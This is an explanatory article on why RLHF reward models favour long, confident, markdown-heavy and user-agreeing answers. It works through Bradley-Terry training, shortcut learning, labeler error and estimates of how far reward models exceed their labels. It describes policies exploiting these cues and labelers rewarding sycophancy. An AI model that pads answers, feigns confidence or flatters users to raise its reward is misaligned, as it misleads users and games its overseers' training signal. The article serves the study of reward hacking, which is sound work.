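# Why reward models favour length, confident tone and formatting over quality

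## How a reward model is trained and how cues compete

A reward model is a neural network, usually a fine-tuned language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train another language model, the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Many reward models give long, confident or heavily formatted answers higher scores than the human choices they were trained on justify. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper on summarizing Reddit posts, noted that its reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did.

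Length, tone, formatting and correctness can all correlate with human approval, so a network can lower its training error by using any of them, and it learns to use some mixture. Image recognition researchers have long asked whether networks rely on colour, texture or shape, and one of their answers is that networks learn the simplest feature that works. Whether this is also true of reward models depends a lot on how people train them.

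### From pairs of answers to a score

To train a reward model, developers start by gathering prompts, having language models write several answers to each, and recording which answer a judge prefers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and the reward-model data covered 33,000 prompts. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used human judgements for one dataset, StackExchange upvotes for another, and for a third, labels based on the instructions a model was given when writing each answer. A carefully prompted language model can also be the judge, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes in describing the standard method.

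In an invented example, a labeler compares two answers to the question of which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. The first, which is correct, reads, "Jupiter, I think. It turns once in about ten hours." The second is about sixty words long and says the planet is, without any doubt, Mercury. Its bullet points say that Mercury is the smallest planet, lies closest to the Sun and completes its orbit in 88 days. These facts are all true, but the conclusion is false because Mercury takes about 59 Earth days to turn once. A labeler who looks it up will pick the Jupiter answer, but one who is rushing to get through forty more pairs may well pick Mercury.

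Developers build a reward model by replacing the last layer of an existing language model. That layer normally turns the network's internal state into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and adds a layer that converts the internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Some newer reward models write a critique before the score, but the single-number design is still standard.

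The training objective comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for pairwise preference data. If $r(x,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

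Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

where $m$ is the reward margin. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Mercury answer 3 and the Jupiter answer 1. If the labeler chose Jupiter, the margin is −2, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes hard to reverse the order. If the labeler chose Mercury, the margin is +2, the loss is 0.13, and little changes. Scores of 103 and 101 would give exactly the same losses, because the loss depends on the margin and on nothing else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

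This matters for the choice among features. Imagine a reward model so crude that its score is a weighted sum of features $f_k$, such as word count or correctness. Then

$$m = \sum_k w_k \big(f_k(y_w) - f_k(y_l)\big), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\big(f_k(y_w) - f_k(y_l)\big).$$

Features that the two answers share cancel out, so a pair of equally long answers doesn't change the weight on length. When a feature differs, its weight changes in proportion to the difference. One vote for the Mercury answer therefore raises the weights on length, bullet points and assured tone, and lowers the weight on correctness. The label doesn't show which of these features led the labeler to choose that answer. A real reward model is far more flexible than a weighted sum, but its labels contain no more information.

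The developers then train the policy by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. From each score they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, partly because the scores become unreliable on text unlike the answers the reward model was trained on. The penalty limits the damage from a badly learned score but doesn't correct it. If length alone raises the score, the policy can still gain by writing more.

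### Cues, proxies and excess reliance

A cue is any feature of an answer that a reward model could use to predict the label. Applied to the planets, the cues disagree:

| Cue | Jupiter answer | Mercury answer | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 words | about 60 words | Mercury |
| Formatting | plain text | bullet points | Mercury |
| Tone | "I think" | "without any doubt" | Mercury |
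| Correctness | right | wrong | Jupiter |

A proxy is a cue that a trained system relies on instead of the quality the labels were meant to measure. If a reward model ranked the Mercury answer first because it is longer, length would be a proxy.

Predictivity is how often a cue, used alone, gives the right training label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, write it as $\rho = \Pr(y = \operatorname{sign}(z))$, where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1, and $z$ is the value of the cue. For preference pairs, let $z$ be the length of the first answer minus the length of the second, and let $y$ be +1 if the labeler preferred the first. The predictivity of length is then the share of pairs in which the labeler preferred the longer answer. This is also the accuracy of the length heuristic, which always picks the longer answer, and a value of 0.5 is no better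 than chance.

Reliance is how strongly the trained model's output depends on a cue. Hermann and colleagues measure it for two cues at a time, a "core" cue and a less predictive "shortcut". They lay test points over all combinations of the two and compare how closely the model's decisions follow each. A score of +1 means that the decisions follow only the shortcut, and −1 that they follow only the core cue. When the cues are correlated, even the statistically best classifier makes some use of the shortcut, so they subtract what that classifier does:

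$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

They call the result shortcut bias; excess reliance is a plainer name for it.

To see why the subtraction is needed, suppose that labelers choose the correct answer in 80% of pairs and the longer answer in 60%, and that the two cues' errors are independent. The best predictor of the labels gives correctness a weight of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and length a weight of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. In the planets example, it scores Jupiter 0.98 above Mercury, which corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeler chose Jupiter. This predictor would be less accurate if it ignored length. A reward model that gave length a weight of 2 would rank Mercury first, and 1.59 of that weight would be excess.

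A weight of 1 on length would also be more than double the optimum, but Jupiter would still be ahead, so a measure that counts only decisions would not detect the excess weight. That is tolerable for a classifier but less so for a reward model, because the policy is trained on the scores themselves and a length bonus rewards longer answers even where it doesn't reverse a ranking.

A reward model can also use a proxy without relying on it excessively. The optimal predictor in the example has no excess reliance, but it still rewards length because the labelers did. If this is a fault, it comes from the labels. Only reliance beyond the optimum needs to be explained by the network and its training.

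### The competing-cue experiment

To find out which cue a network relies on when several predict the label, researchers train it on data where the cues agree and test it on items where they disagree. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this with images of simple coloured shapes in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* In the training set, each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so a network could reach perfect accuracy by learning any one of them. The test images mixed these values. For example, a small blue triangle might have the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, so the class that the network assigned to it showed which cue the network had used.

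The networks relied on colour far more than on any other cue. Scimeca and colleagues tested a feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and all three were nearly 100% accurate when their predictions were scored by colour. When the same predictions were scored by any other cue, the feedforward network and the transformer got 33%, which is chance with three classes. The ranking was much the same across ten random initialisations. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) likewise found that networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to simplicity, meaning that a shorter program can compute the colour rule. Their experiment gives this explanation some support because it rules out the obvious alternatives. Every cue was equally predictive, every label was clean, and the networks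 had seen no other data.

The same design works for preference pairs. Suppose that in every training pair the correct answer is also the longer, bulleted and more confident one. A reward model that learned to prefer correct answers would fit these pairs perfectly, and so would one that learned to prefer longer answers. The planets pair can then test what the model learned. A higher score for the Jupiter answer suggests correctness, while a higher score for the Mercury answer suggests length, bullets or tone. Separating those three cues requires a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of an answer that differ as nearly as possible in a single cue, such as the Mercury answer with its bullet points and the same answer run together into a paragraph.

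The design of a test item can change which cue a model appears to follow. In the best-known experiment of this type, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), researchers combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant and found that standard image classifiers lean towards texture. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) adapted those images to resemble the tests that psychologists give to children, and found that a wide range of pretrained networks favoured shape. Similarly, a reward model that favours a sixty-word answer over a ten-word one might not favour the longer answer when the gap is only five words.

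### Where reward models depart from the laboratory

In the coloured-shape experiment, each cue gave the right label every time, but in preference data neither length nor correctness does, and one may be more predictive than the other. If a reward model prefers the Mercury answer, length may simply have been the better predictor of the labels it was trained on, in which case a bias towards simple features isn't needed to explain the preference. However, Hermann and Lampinen report cases in which an easy, weakly predictive feature suppressed a harder and more predictive one. To tell these explanations apart, one must know how predictive each cue is and how the best predictor would combine them. An experimenter can compute this for synthetic data but has to estimate it for real answers. Length is much easier to measure than correctness, because a script can count the words in a whole dataset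 in seconds, while a person has to check the facts.

Preference labels are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If their errors were independent, each labeler would depart from a common standard in about 16% of pairs. Such noise moves the predictivity of every cue towards 0.5. It also means that no short rule fits all the labels, so any claim that the network learned the simplest rule must specify how much error is acceptable in exchange for a shorter rule.

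Errors that labelers share do more harm to the inference, and agreement rates do not reveal them, because two people who fall for the same confident answer will agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes an earlier project in which labelers rated summaries highly that the researchers thought were fairly poor. If labelers reward confidence, a reward model that learns to favour confident answers has learned accurately from its labels. An experimenter who assumes the labels are correct will mistake this for a preference of the network's own.

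A reward model starts from a language model that has been pretrained on an enormous amount of text and often fine-tuned to follow instructions. Hermann and Lampinen found that a network came to favour the cue that a simple linear classifier could already read best from its internal state before training. In a reward model, that initial state comes from pretraining, which can change how easily a network extracts a given feature, as Hermann and colleagues observed in image classifiers. The cue that is simpler to write down is therefore not necessarily easier for the network to use. Counting words takes one line of code and working out that Jupiter has the shortest day takes a good deal of astronomy, but that fact may well have appeared many times in a large language model's pretraining text.

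## What human preference labels reward in length, tone and formatting

### When a cue is spurious

Favouring longer answers is a mistake only where the extra length is worth nothing to the person who asked. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a definition that separates the harmless cases from the harmful ones. Start with a list of measurable features of an answer, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length, politeness and hedging. A feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed:

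$$E[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K] = E[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}].$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, meaning how good the answer really is, and the expectation is over the prompts and answers in the researchers' audit. A feature that fails the condition is "structurally relevant".

There are two ways to lengthen the ten-word Jupiter answer. One is to add that Saturn comes next, at about ten and a half hours, and that Earth takes 24. The other is to repeat three times that Jupiter turns fastest. If the list of features includes length but nothing about content, length will probably count as relevant, because longer answers tend to say more. If the list also includes a count of relevant facts, length only distinguishes answers that give the same facts in more or fewer words. It may well be spurious then, or it may be relevant with a negative sign, since repetition wastes the reader's time.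 If the sign is negative, a reward model that rewards length has it wrong.

Whether length is spurious depends on which other features are on the list. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that length affects quality in several ways at once, and that their definition may therefore class it as relevant. The definition also refers to a true reward that nobody can observe. In practice, researchers vary content and length as separately as they can and see how judges respond.

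### Longer answers that say more

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, studied length bias with a language model as the judge. They propose that the quality a judge perceives has two parts, $Q \propto D + H$. Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the judge accepts the answer on grounds unrelated to length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy. GPT-4 answered 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard set of user instructions, once normally and once under each of several extra instructions. GPT-4 then compared each answer written under an extra instruction with the normal one, so a win rate of 50% means the extra instruction made no difference.

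Answers pasted three times over, which tripled their length without adding information, won less than half of their comparisons, and so did answers padded with trivia and tangents. GPT-4's answers won 65.8% of comparisons when it was told to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly and 16.0% when it was told to keep to the crucial points. Hu and colleagues also recruited 25 people who work with language models, and these raters preferred the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8% of the time. Longer answers won more often only up to a point. Answers averaging 146 words won 20.7% of the time against normal answers averaging 364 words. The win rate rose to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913.

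These results suggest that a good judge favours longer answers mainly because they contain more content. They don't fully separate length from content, though, because the entropy measure itself rises with length, and a request for detail may also change an answer's accuracy or organisation. The result also depends on the judge. When Hu and colleagues used the much smaller Llama3-8B, the copied-and-pasted answers had a significantly higher win rate. If such a weak judge labelled the training pairs, a reward model trained on them could learn to reward length regardless of content.

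Correcting for length can also remove credit for useful content. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the difference in length and other features, then sets the length difference to zero to estimate what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. This works well for ranking models, raising the correlation with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. But Hu and colleagues found that it gives GPT-4's concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, more than three times what their human raters gave them. The raters presumably marked the short answers down for what they left out.

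### Prompts that call for more detail

How much detail people want also depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast requests that begin "Explain to me like I'm five", where they think users want a long answer, with a specific question about what makes garlic spicy, where a short one will do. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), gives the reward model three outputs: a quality score $q$, a length score $\ell$, and a weight $p$ that depends on the prompt alone. The final score is

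$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

During training, extra loss terms push $q$ to be uncorrelated with the number of tokens and $\ell$ to be strongly correlated with it. Bu and colleagues trained this model on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to questions. They also trained an ordinary reward model and two that suppress length on every prompt, one by balancing the data and the other, ODIN, by changing the network.

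| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Error rate where the shorter answer won | Error rate where the longer answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Suppressing length everywhere lowered accuracy by three or four points, so length must have helped to predict the labels in a way that the debiased models couldn't replace. ALBM recovered the lost accuracy. Bu and colleagues also trained policies with the reward models. The ALBM policy's answers were about an eighth shorter than the ordinary policy's. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy's answers in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 28%.

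The evidence that certain prompts call for length is weaker than the table may suggest. Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the last two columns "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive", but they sorted the pairs by which answer was longer, not by what the prompt asked for. Their analysis of Reddit data is more relevant. The correlation between human ratings and length differed between forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and ALBM's use of length followed those differences more closely than ODIN's did. Even so, accuracy here means agreement with the labelers, so it can't show whether a labeler wanted the detail or was just impressed by the length.

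### Confident wording and agreement with the user

The evidence that labelers make mistakes is more direct for tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain, while a baseline set had no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. Hosking and colleagues then checked about 300 of the answers themselves for each type of error. The percentages below are the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

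| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found the most errors in the authoritative answers, where the crowdworkers reported the fewest, even though the instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers' error rate was more than half the authors' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for authoritative ones. The authors concede that their annotations are not a neutral standard, and the cautious answers were often shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong. Neither point explains why the crowdworkers' error count fell from cautious to authoritative answers while the authors' count rose.

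Ratings of overall quality also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.68. That figure is harder to interpret, since good answers may sound more assured. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings, but by much less than refusals to answer. The results suggest that people like these give confident wording too much credit when they label answers, partly because it hides errors they would otherwise penalise.

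Labelers also seem to like answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices between assistant answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness, then used logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

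The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices using only 23 features with ordinary names. That was almost as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, which predicted about 72%, though the preference model may have used different features.

Sharma and colleagues' regression didn't separate flattery from agreeing with a user who is right, which is no fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer was preferred 59% of the time. The figure was also 59% in data from Chatbot Arena, but only 52% in Community Alignment,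 a dataset built to study diverse values with annotators from five countries.

Part of this preference for agreement is justified. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the agreeable answer was preferred more often, by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed more on invalid claims about moral or personal matters, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute some of this difference to what each project asked people to do. Arena voters may pick whichever answer they like, whereas annotators in a study of values may be more careful about what they endorse.

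They also raise the possibility that, if most users in a dataset are right, labelers can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model to favour agreement in general. "Agree with the user" and "agree with the user when the user is right" are then competing cues that rarely favour different responses in training.

### Length and markdown in public votes

Chatbot Arena's votes also allow an estimate of how much length and formatting count. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran the site, adds style to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the competitors. If $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, the probability that A's answer wins becomes

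$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),$$

where $z_k$ is a normalised version of $(f_{k,A} - f_{k,B})/(f_{k,A} + f_{k,B})$ and $f_k$ is the number of tokens, lists, headers or bold elements in an answer. (Markdown is the plain-text code that produces the last three.) Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens matter a great deal between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520.

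In the regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, lists 0.031, headers 0.024 and bold text 0.019. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's would win 56% of the time, and one with a standard deviation more lists would win just under 51%. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for the long answers that tend to contain them. A reward model that scores lists highly could have learned the same association from its labels.

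Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and that something unmeasured could make answers both longer and better. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer to a hard question longer and more likely to be right. The model strengths $\beta$ don't correct for this, because they measure each model's average quality and not whether it got this particular question right.

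Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives a good reason for caution about treating the link between length and preference as causal. Its data come from people who were already chatting with a model and agreed to compare two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. But in Scale AI's regression, which controls for length and markdown, answers that took longer to load also did better. Few people enjoy waiting, so Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, or that the regression may have missed a common cause. A missing cause could also inflate the coefficient for length.

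### Copying the labels and going beyond them

A reward model trained on quality ratings from Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers would probably learn to score answers that sound authoritative highly, even when they are wrong. That fault would come from the labels. Only excess reliance, where a model weights a cue more heavily than its labels justify, is evidence about how networks choose cues.

This standard rules out some apparent evidence. Hu and colleagues ran ten widely used reward models on GPT-4's concise, normal and detailed answers. All ten gave the concise answers the lowest average score and the detailed ones the highest. Hu and colleagues present this as length bias, but their human raters had the same order of preference, so the order alone doesn't show that the models favour length more than people do.

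A rough comparison of score margins with human choices suggests that most of the reward models' preference for length reflects what people wanted, with perhaps some excess for the longest answers. Averaged over the ten models, normal answers scored 2.08 above concise ones, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to an 89% chance of being preferred. Human raters preferred the normal answers about 89% of the time. Detailed answers scored 0.86 above normal ones, which converts to 70%, while the raters preferred them 62% of the time. The comparison is rough because the ten models use different scales, an average margin doesn't convert exactly into an average probability, and these raters did not label the training data.

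A fair test of whether a reward model gives a feature too much weight has to use the labels the model was trained on and account for answer quality. The labels matter because a weight on agreement that Chatbot Arena votes would justify might be excessive for Community Alignment. Quality matters because longer answers may be better. In the HH-RLHF test pairs that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, the preferred answer was the longer one 58% of the time, but part of that figure may be due to quality. A researcher who regresses the labels on length alone will attribute the whole effect to length and overestimate the weight on length that the labels justify. A reward model that judges quality well but adds an unnecessary bonus for length may then appear to have no excess.

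### What comparisons cannot identify

One objection to dividing the blame this way is that preference data cannot fully identify the true reward. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no predicted preference. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a shift for each prompt, however many a developer collects. Lamparth and colleagues add that under this kind of ambiguity a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

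The shift cannot cause that confusion by itself. It raises both answers to a prompt equally, whereas a bonus for length changes the margin between them. A more serious ambiguity arises because labelers can misjudge. Let $q$ be the quality of an answer apart from its length, and suppose that labelers choose according to

$$u(x,y) = q(x,y) + k \cdot \text{length}(y).$$

The true reward is $u$ if longer answers really leave people better off, and $q$ if length merely impresses them, in which case the length term is an error. Both accounts predict the same choices on every pair, so more comparisons of the same kind cannot show which is right, though other evidence might. Hosking and colleagues checked the facts themselves, so they could say that crowdworkers overrated authoritative answers. LMSYS proposes randomised trials to measure the effect of length and markdown.

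This objection does not undermine excess reliance, which is measured against the best predictor of the labels, not the true reward. That predictor follows $u$ whether the length term reflects a real benefit or a mistake. A researcher can therefore find that a reward model gives length too much weight without deciding how much length people ought to want. But they cannot conclude that the predictor is itself a good reward.

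The benchmark fails when cues always occur together in training, as in the coloured-shape experiment, because there is then no single best predictor from which to measure an excess. Real datasets are rarely this extreme, but they can come close for some kinds of prompt. For example, if most users in a dataset are right, agreeing with them usually coincides with being correct. In such cases the labels don't determine which cue the reward model learns, so its preference must come from its architecture, pretraining or training method.

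## How far reward models exceed the labels

Singhal and colleagues report figures for both the labels and the reward models trained on them, so the two can be compared. They trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets, starting each time from Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs labelled by humans, and Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers labelled by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, and its labels record which reply a language model wrote under the better instructions.

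For the labels, they calculated the accuracy of the length heuristic. For the reward models, they measured accuracy on held-out pairs, then sampled eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set. The last column below is converted from that correlation, as the next subsection explains.

| Dataset | Labels favour the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Longer answer scores higher (estimate) |
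|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 69% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73% |

Reward model scores correlate strongly with length, even though the labels favour longer responses only slightly. Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the highest correlation, although its labels favour length the least.

### From a correlation to a rate

A correlation of 0.72 and a share of 55.7% are on different scales. To compare them, take two answers to the same prompt and let $\Delta L$ be the difference in their lengths and $\Delta R$ the difference in their rewards. Suppose the two differences are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation $r$. After rescaling each to a standard deviation of 1,

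$$\Delta R = r\,\Delta L + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $\Delta L$. Each pair of answers is then a point in the plane with coordinates $(\Delta L, Z)$, and it is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The longer answer scores higher when $\Delta L$ and $\Delta R$ have the same sign. This happens in two opposite sectors of the plane, each with an angle of $\pi/2 + \arcsin r$, so the share of such pairs is

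$$P(\text{longer answer scores higher}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The share of answer pairs in which a reward model scores the longer answer higher rises from 50% when reward and length are uncorrelated to 100% when they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.72 gives 76%, which is 20 points above the share of WebGPT labels that favour the longer answer. The gap is 9 points on Stack and 10 on RLCD.

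These gaps are only illustrative, because real lengths and rewards are not exactly normally distributed and because the correlations and labels come from different answers. The correlations come from sets of eight answers written by one model, while the labels come from the pairs in the dataset. Eight attempts by one model may vary a lot in length but only a little in quality, and reward would then correlate with length more strongly among them than in the dataset.

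A rough check on WebGPT's own pairs suggests that the mismatch isn't serious there. Bu and colleagues' ordinary reward model picked the longer answer in 64.2% of the WebGPT pairs where the shorter one had won, and in 80.5% of those where the longer one had won. If the longer answer wins 55.7% of pairs overall, this model picked it about 73% of the time. Although the reward model is different, that is close to the estimated 76%.

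Whether a reward model favours length depends partly on its labels. Singhal and colleagues also trained one on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, where its accuracy was 68% and the correlation with length was about −0.3. By the same formula, the longer answer would score higher in only about 40% of pairs. Singhal and colleagues suggest that short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless. Some newer reward models penalise verbosity even when they score helpfulness.

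### Two benchmarks for excess

A predictor can favour longer answers more often than its labels do and still be making the best use of the information it has, so a gap of 20 points isn't necessarily excess. On WebGPT, the labels favour the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. A predictor that uses only length is therefore most accurate when it picks the longer answer every time, while one that predicted every label correctly would pick it in exactly 55.7% of pairs. A reward model lies somewhere between the two, and how often it should pick the longer answer depends on how well it can assess everything else about the answers.

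The planets example shows why. Its best predictor, which could always identify the correct answer, gave correctness a weight of 1.39 and length a weight of 0.41. Now suppose that a network can identify the correct answer only 60% of the time. Since labelers chose the correct answer in 80% of pairs, the network's guess matches the label in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of pairs, which justifies a weight of log(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. The weight on length should stay at 0.41, so the network should rank the longer Mercury answer first even when it has correctly guessed Jupiter. It then relies on length too often compared with a predictor that can always identify the correct answer, but not compared with the best predictor limited to the information the network can extract.

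The same reasoning gives a second benchmark for the three datasets. Let $D$ be the strength of the labelers' preference for one answer over the other, so that its sign gives the label, and again suppose that everything is jointly normal. Running the conversion backwards, the 55.7% on WebGPT means that $D$ has a correlation of 0.18 with length. A reward model with 61.5% accuracy has a correlation of 0.35 with $D$. If a predictor $M$ makes the best use of its information, and that information includes length, its errors are uncorrelated with length. It follows that

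$$\text{corr}(M, L) = \frac{\text{corr}(D, L)}{\text{corr}(M, D)} = \frac{0.18}{0.35} \approx 0.50.$$

The best possible predictor with the reward model's accuracy would produce scores that have a correlation of 0.50 with length, and score the longer answer higher in 67% of pairs. The less accurate a predictor is, the more of its score should come from length.

| Dataset | Predictor that foresees every label | Best predictor with the reward model's accuracy | Reward model (estimate) |
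|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56% | 67% | 76% |
| Stack | 60% | 67% | 69% |
| RLCD | 63% | 66% | 73% |

The excess is 20, 9 and 10 points over the first benchmark, and 9, 2 and 7 over the second. The 2-point excess on Stack is well within the error of such a rough calculation. Careless labels are unpredictable, but this noise makes little difference to the first benchmark. If 16% of the labels were unpredictable, as the agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers suggested, the figure for WebGPT would rise by less than a point.

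Which benchmark to use depends on the question. A developer who plans to train a policy on the scores should use the first, because the policy will score higher by writing longer responses, whatever the reason. Someone who wants to know whether networks prefer simple cues needs the second, because it excludes the reliance that results from judging quality badly. The second benchmark does not explain why the network judges quality badly. A larger network might help, but when Singhal and colleagues tried a 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose only slightly.

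The second calculation also shows that an excess of this size barely lowers accuracy. The WebGPT reward model's score can be split into a part that follows length and a part that doesn't. Giving the two parts the best possible weights would raise accuracy from 61.5% to 62.1%, while removing the length part would lower it to 60.5%. A developer who checks only held-out accuracy would hardly notice the excess, and correcting it in training would bring little gain.

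This may help to reconcile two results about removing length. Bu and colleagues found that suppressing length lowered accuracy on WebGPT. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, found that removing it usually raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. They treat a reward as a sum of two terms,

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(|x|),$$

where $x$ is a prompt with its answer, $|x|$ is the answer's length in characters, $r^*$ is the reward without the bias and $b$ is a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve to the rewards of answers of similar length, and then they subtract it. No retraining is involved. Across 33 reward models, the average RewardBench score rose by 3.11 points, with changes from −1.02 to +9.22.

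The method assumes that the true difference in quality between two answers doesn't depend on their lengths. Like the length correction in AlpacaEval, it can remove deserved credit, so the gain is net of any such losses. The gain is good evidence that most of these reward models give length more weight than RewardBench's labels justify, but the models weren't trained on those labels. A reward model that had learned the right weight for length from WebGPT would also improve after the correction if the test set rewarded length less than WebGPT does.

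When Singhal and colleagues trained policies on their reward models, most of the gain in reward came from longer answers on two of the three datasets. They grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Gains within the bands made up 2% of the total on WebGPT (0.02 of an average gain of 0.82), 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Length again mattered least on Stack, though its answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

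They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Policies trained with this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models beat it in 58% and 63%. The learned reward models therefore added little that the judges could detect, though the judges were OpenAI models, which may favour length themselves.

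### Rewriting an answer twice

A correlation between length and score can't show that length itself raised the score, because longer answers may also be more complete. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures a feature's effect by asking a language model to rewrite an answer, adding or removing only that feature. But the rewriters make other changes too. GPT-4o, for example, fixes typos without being asked.

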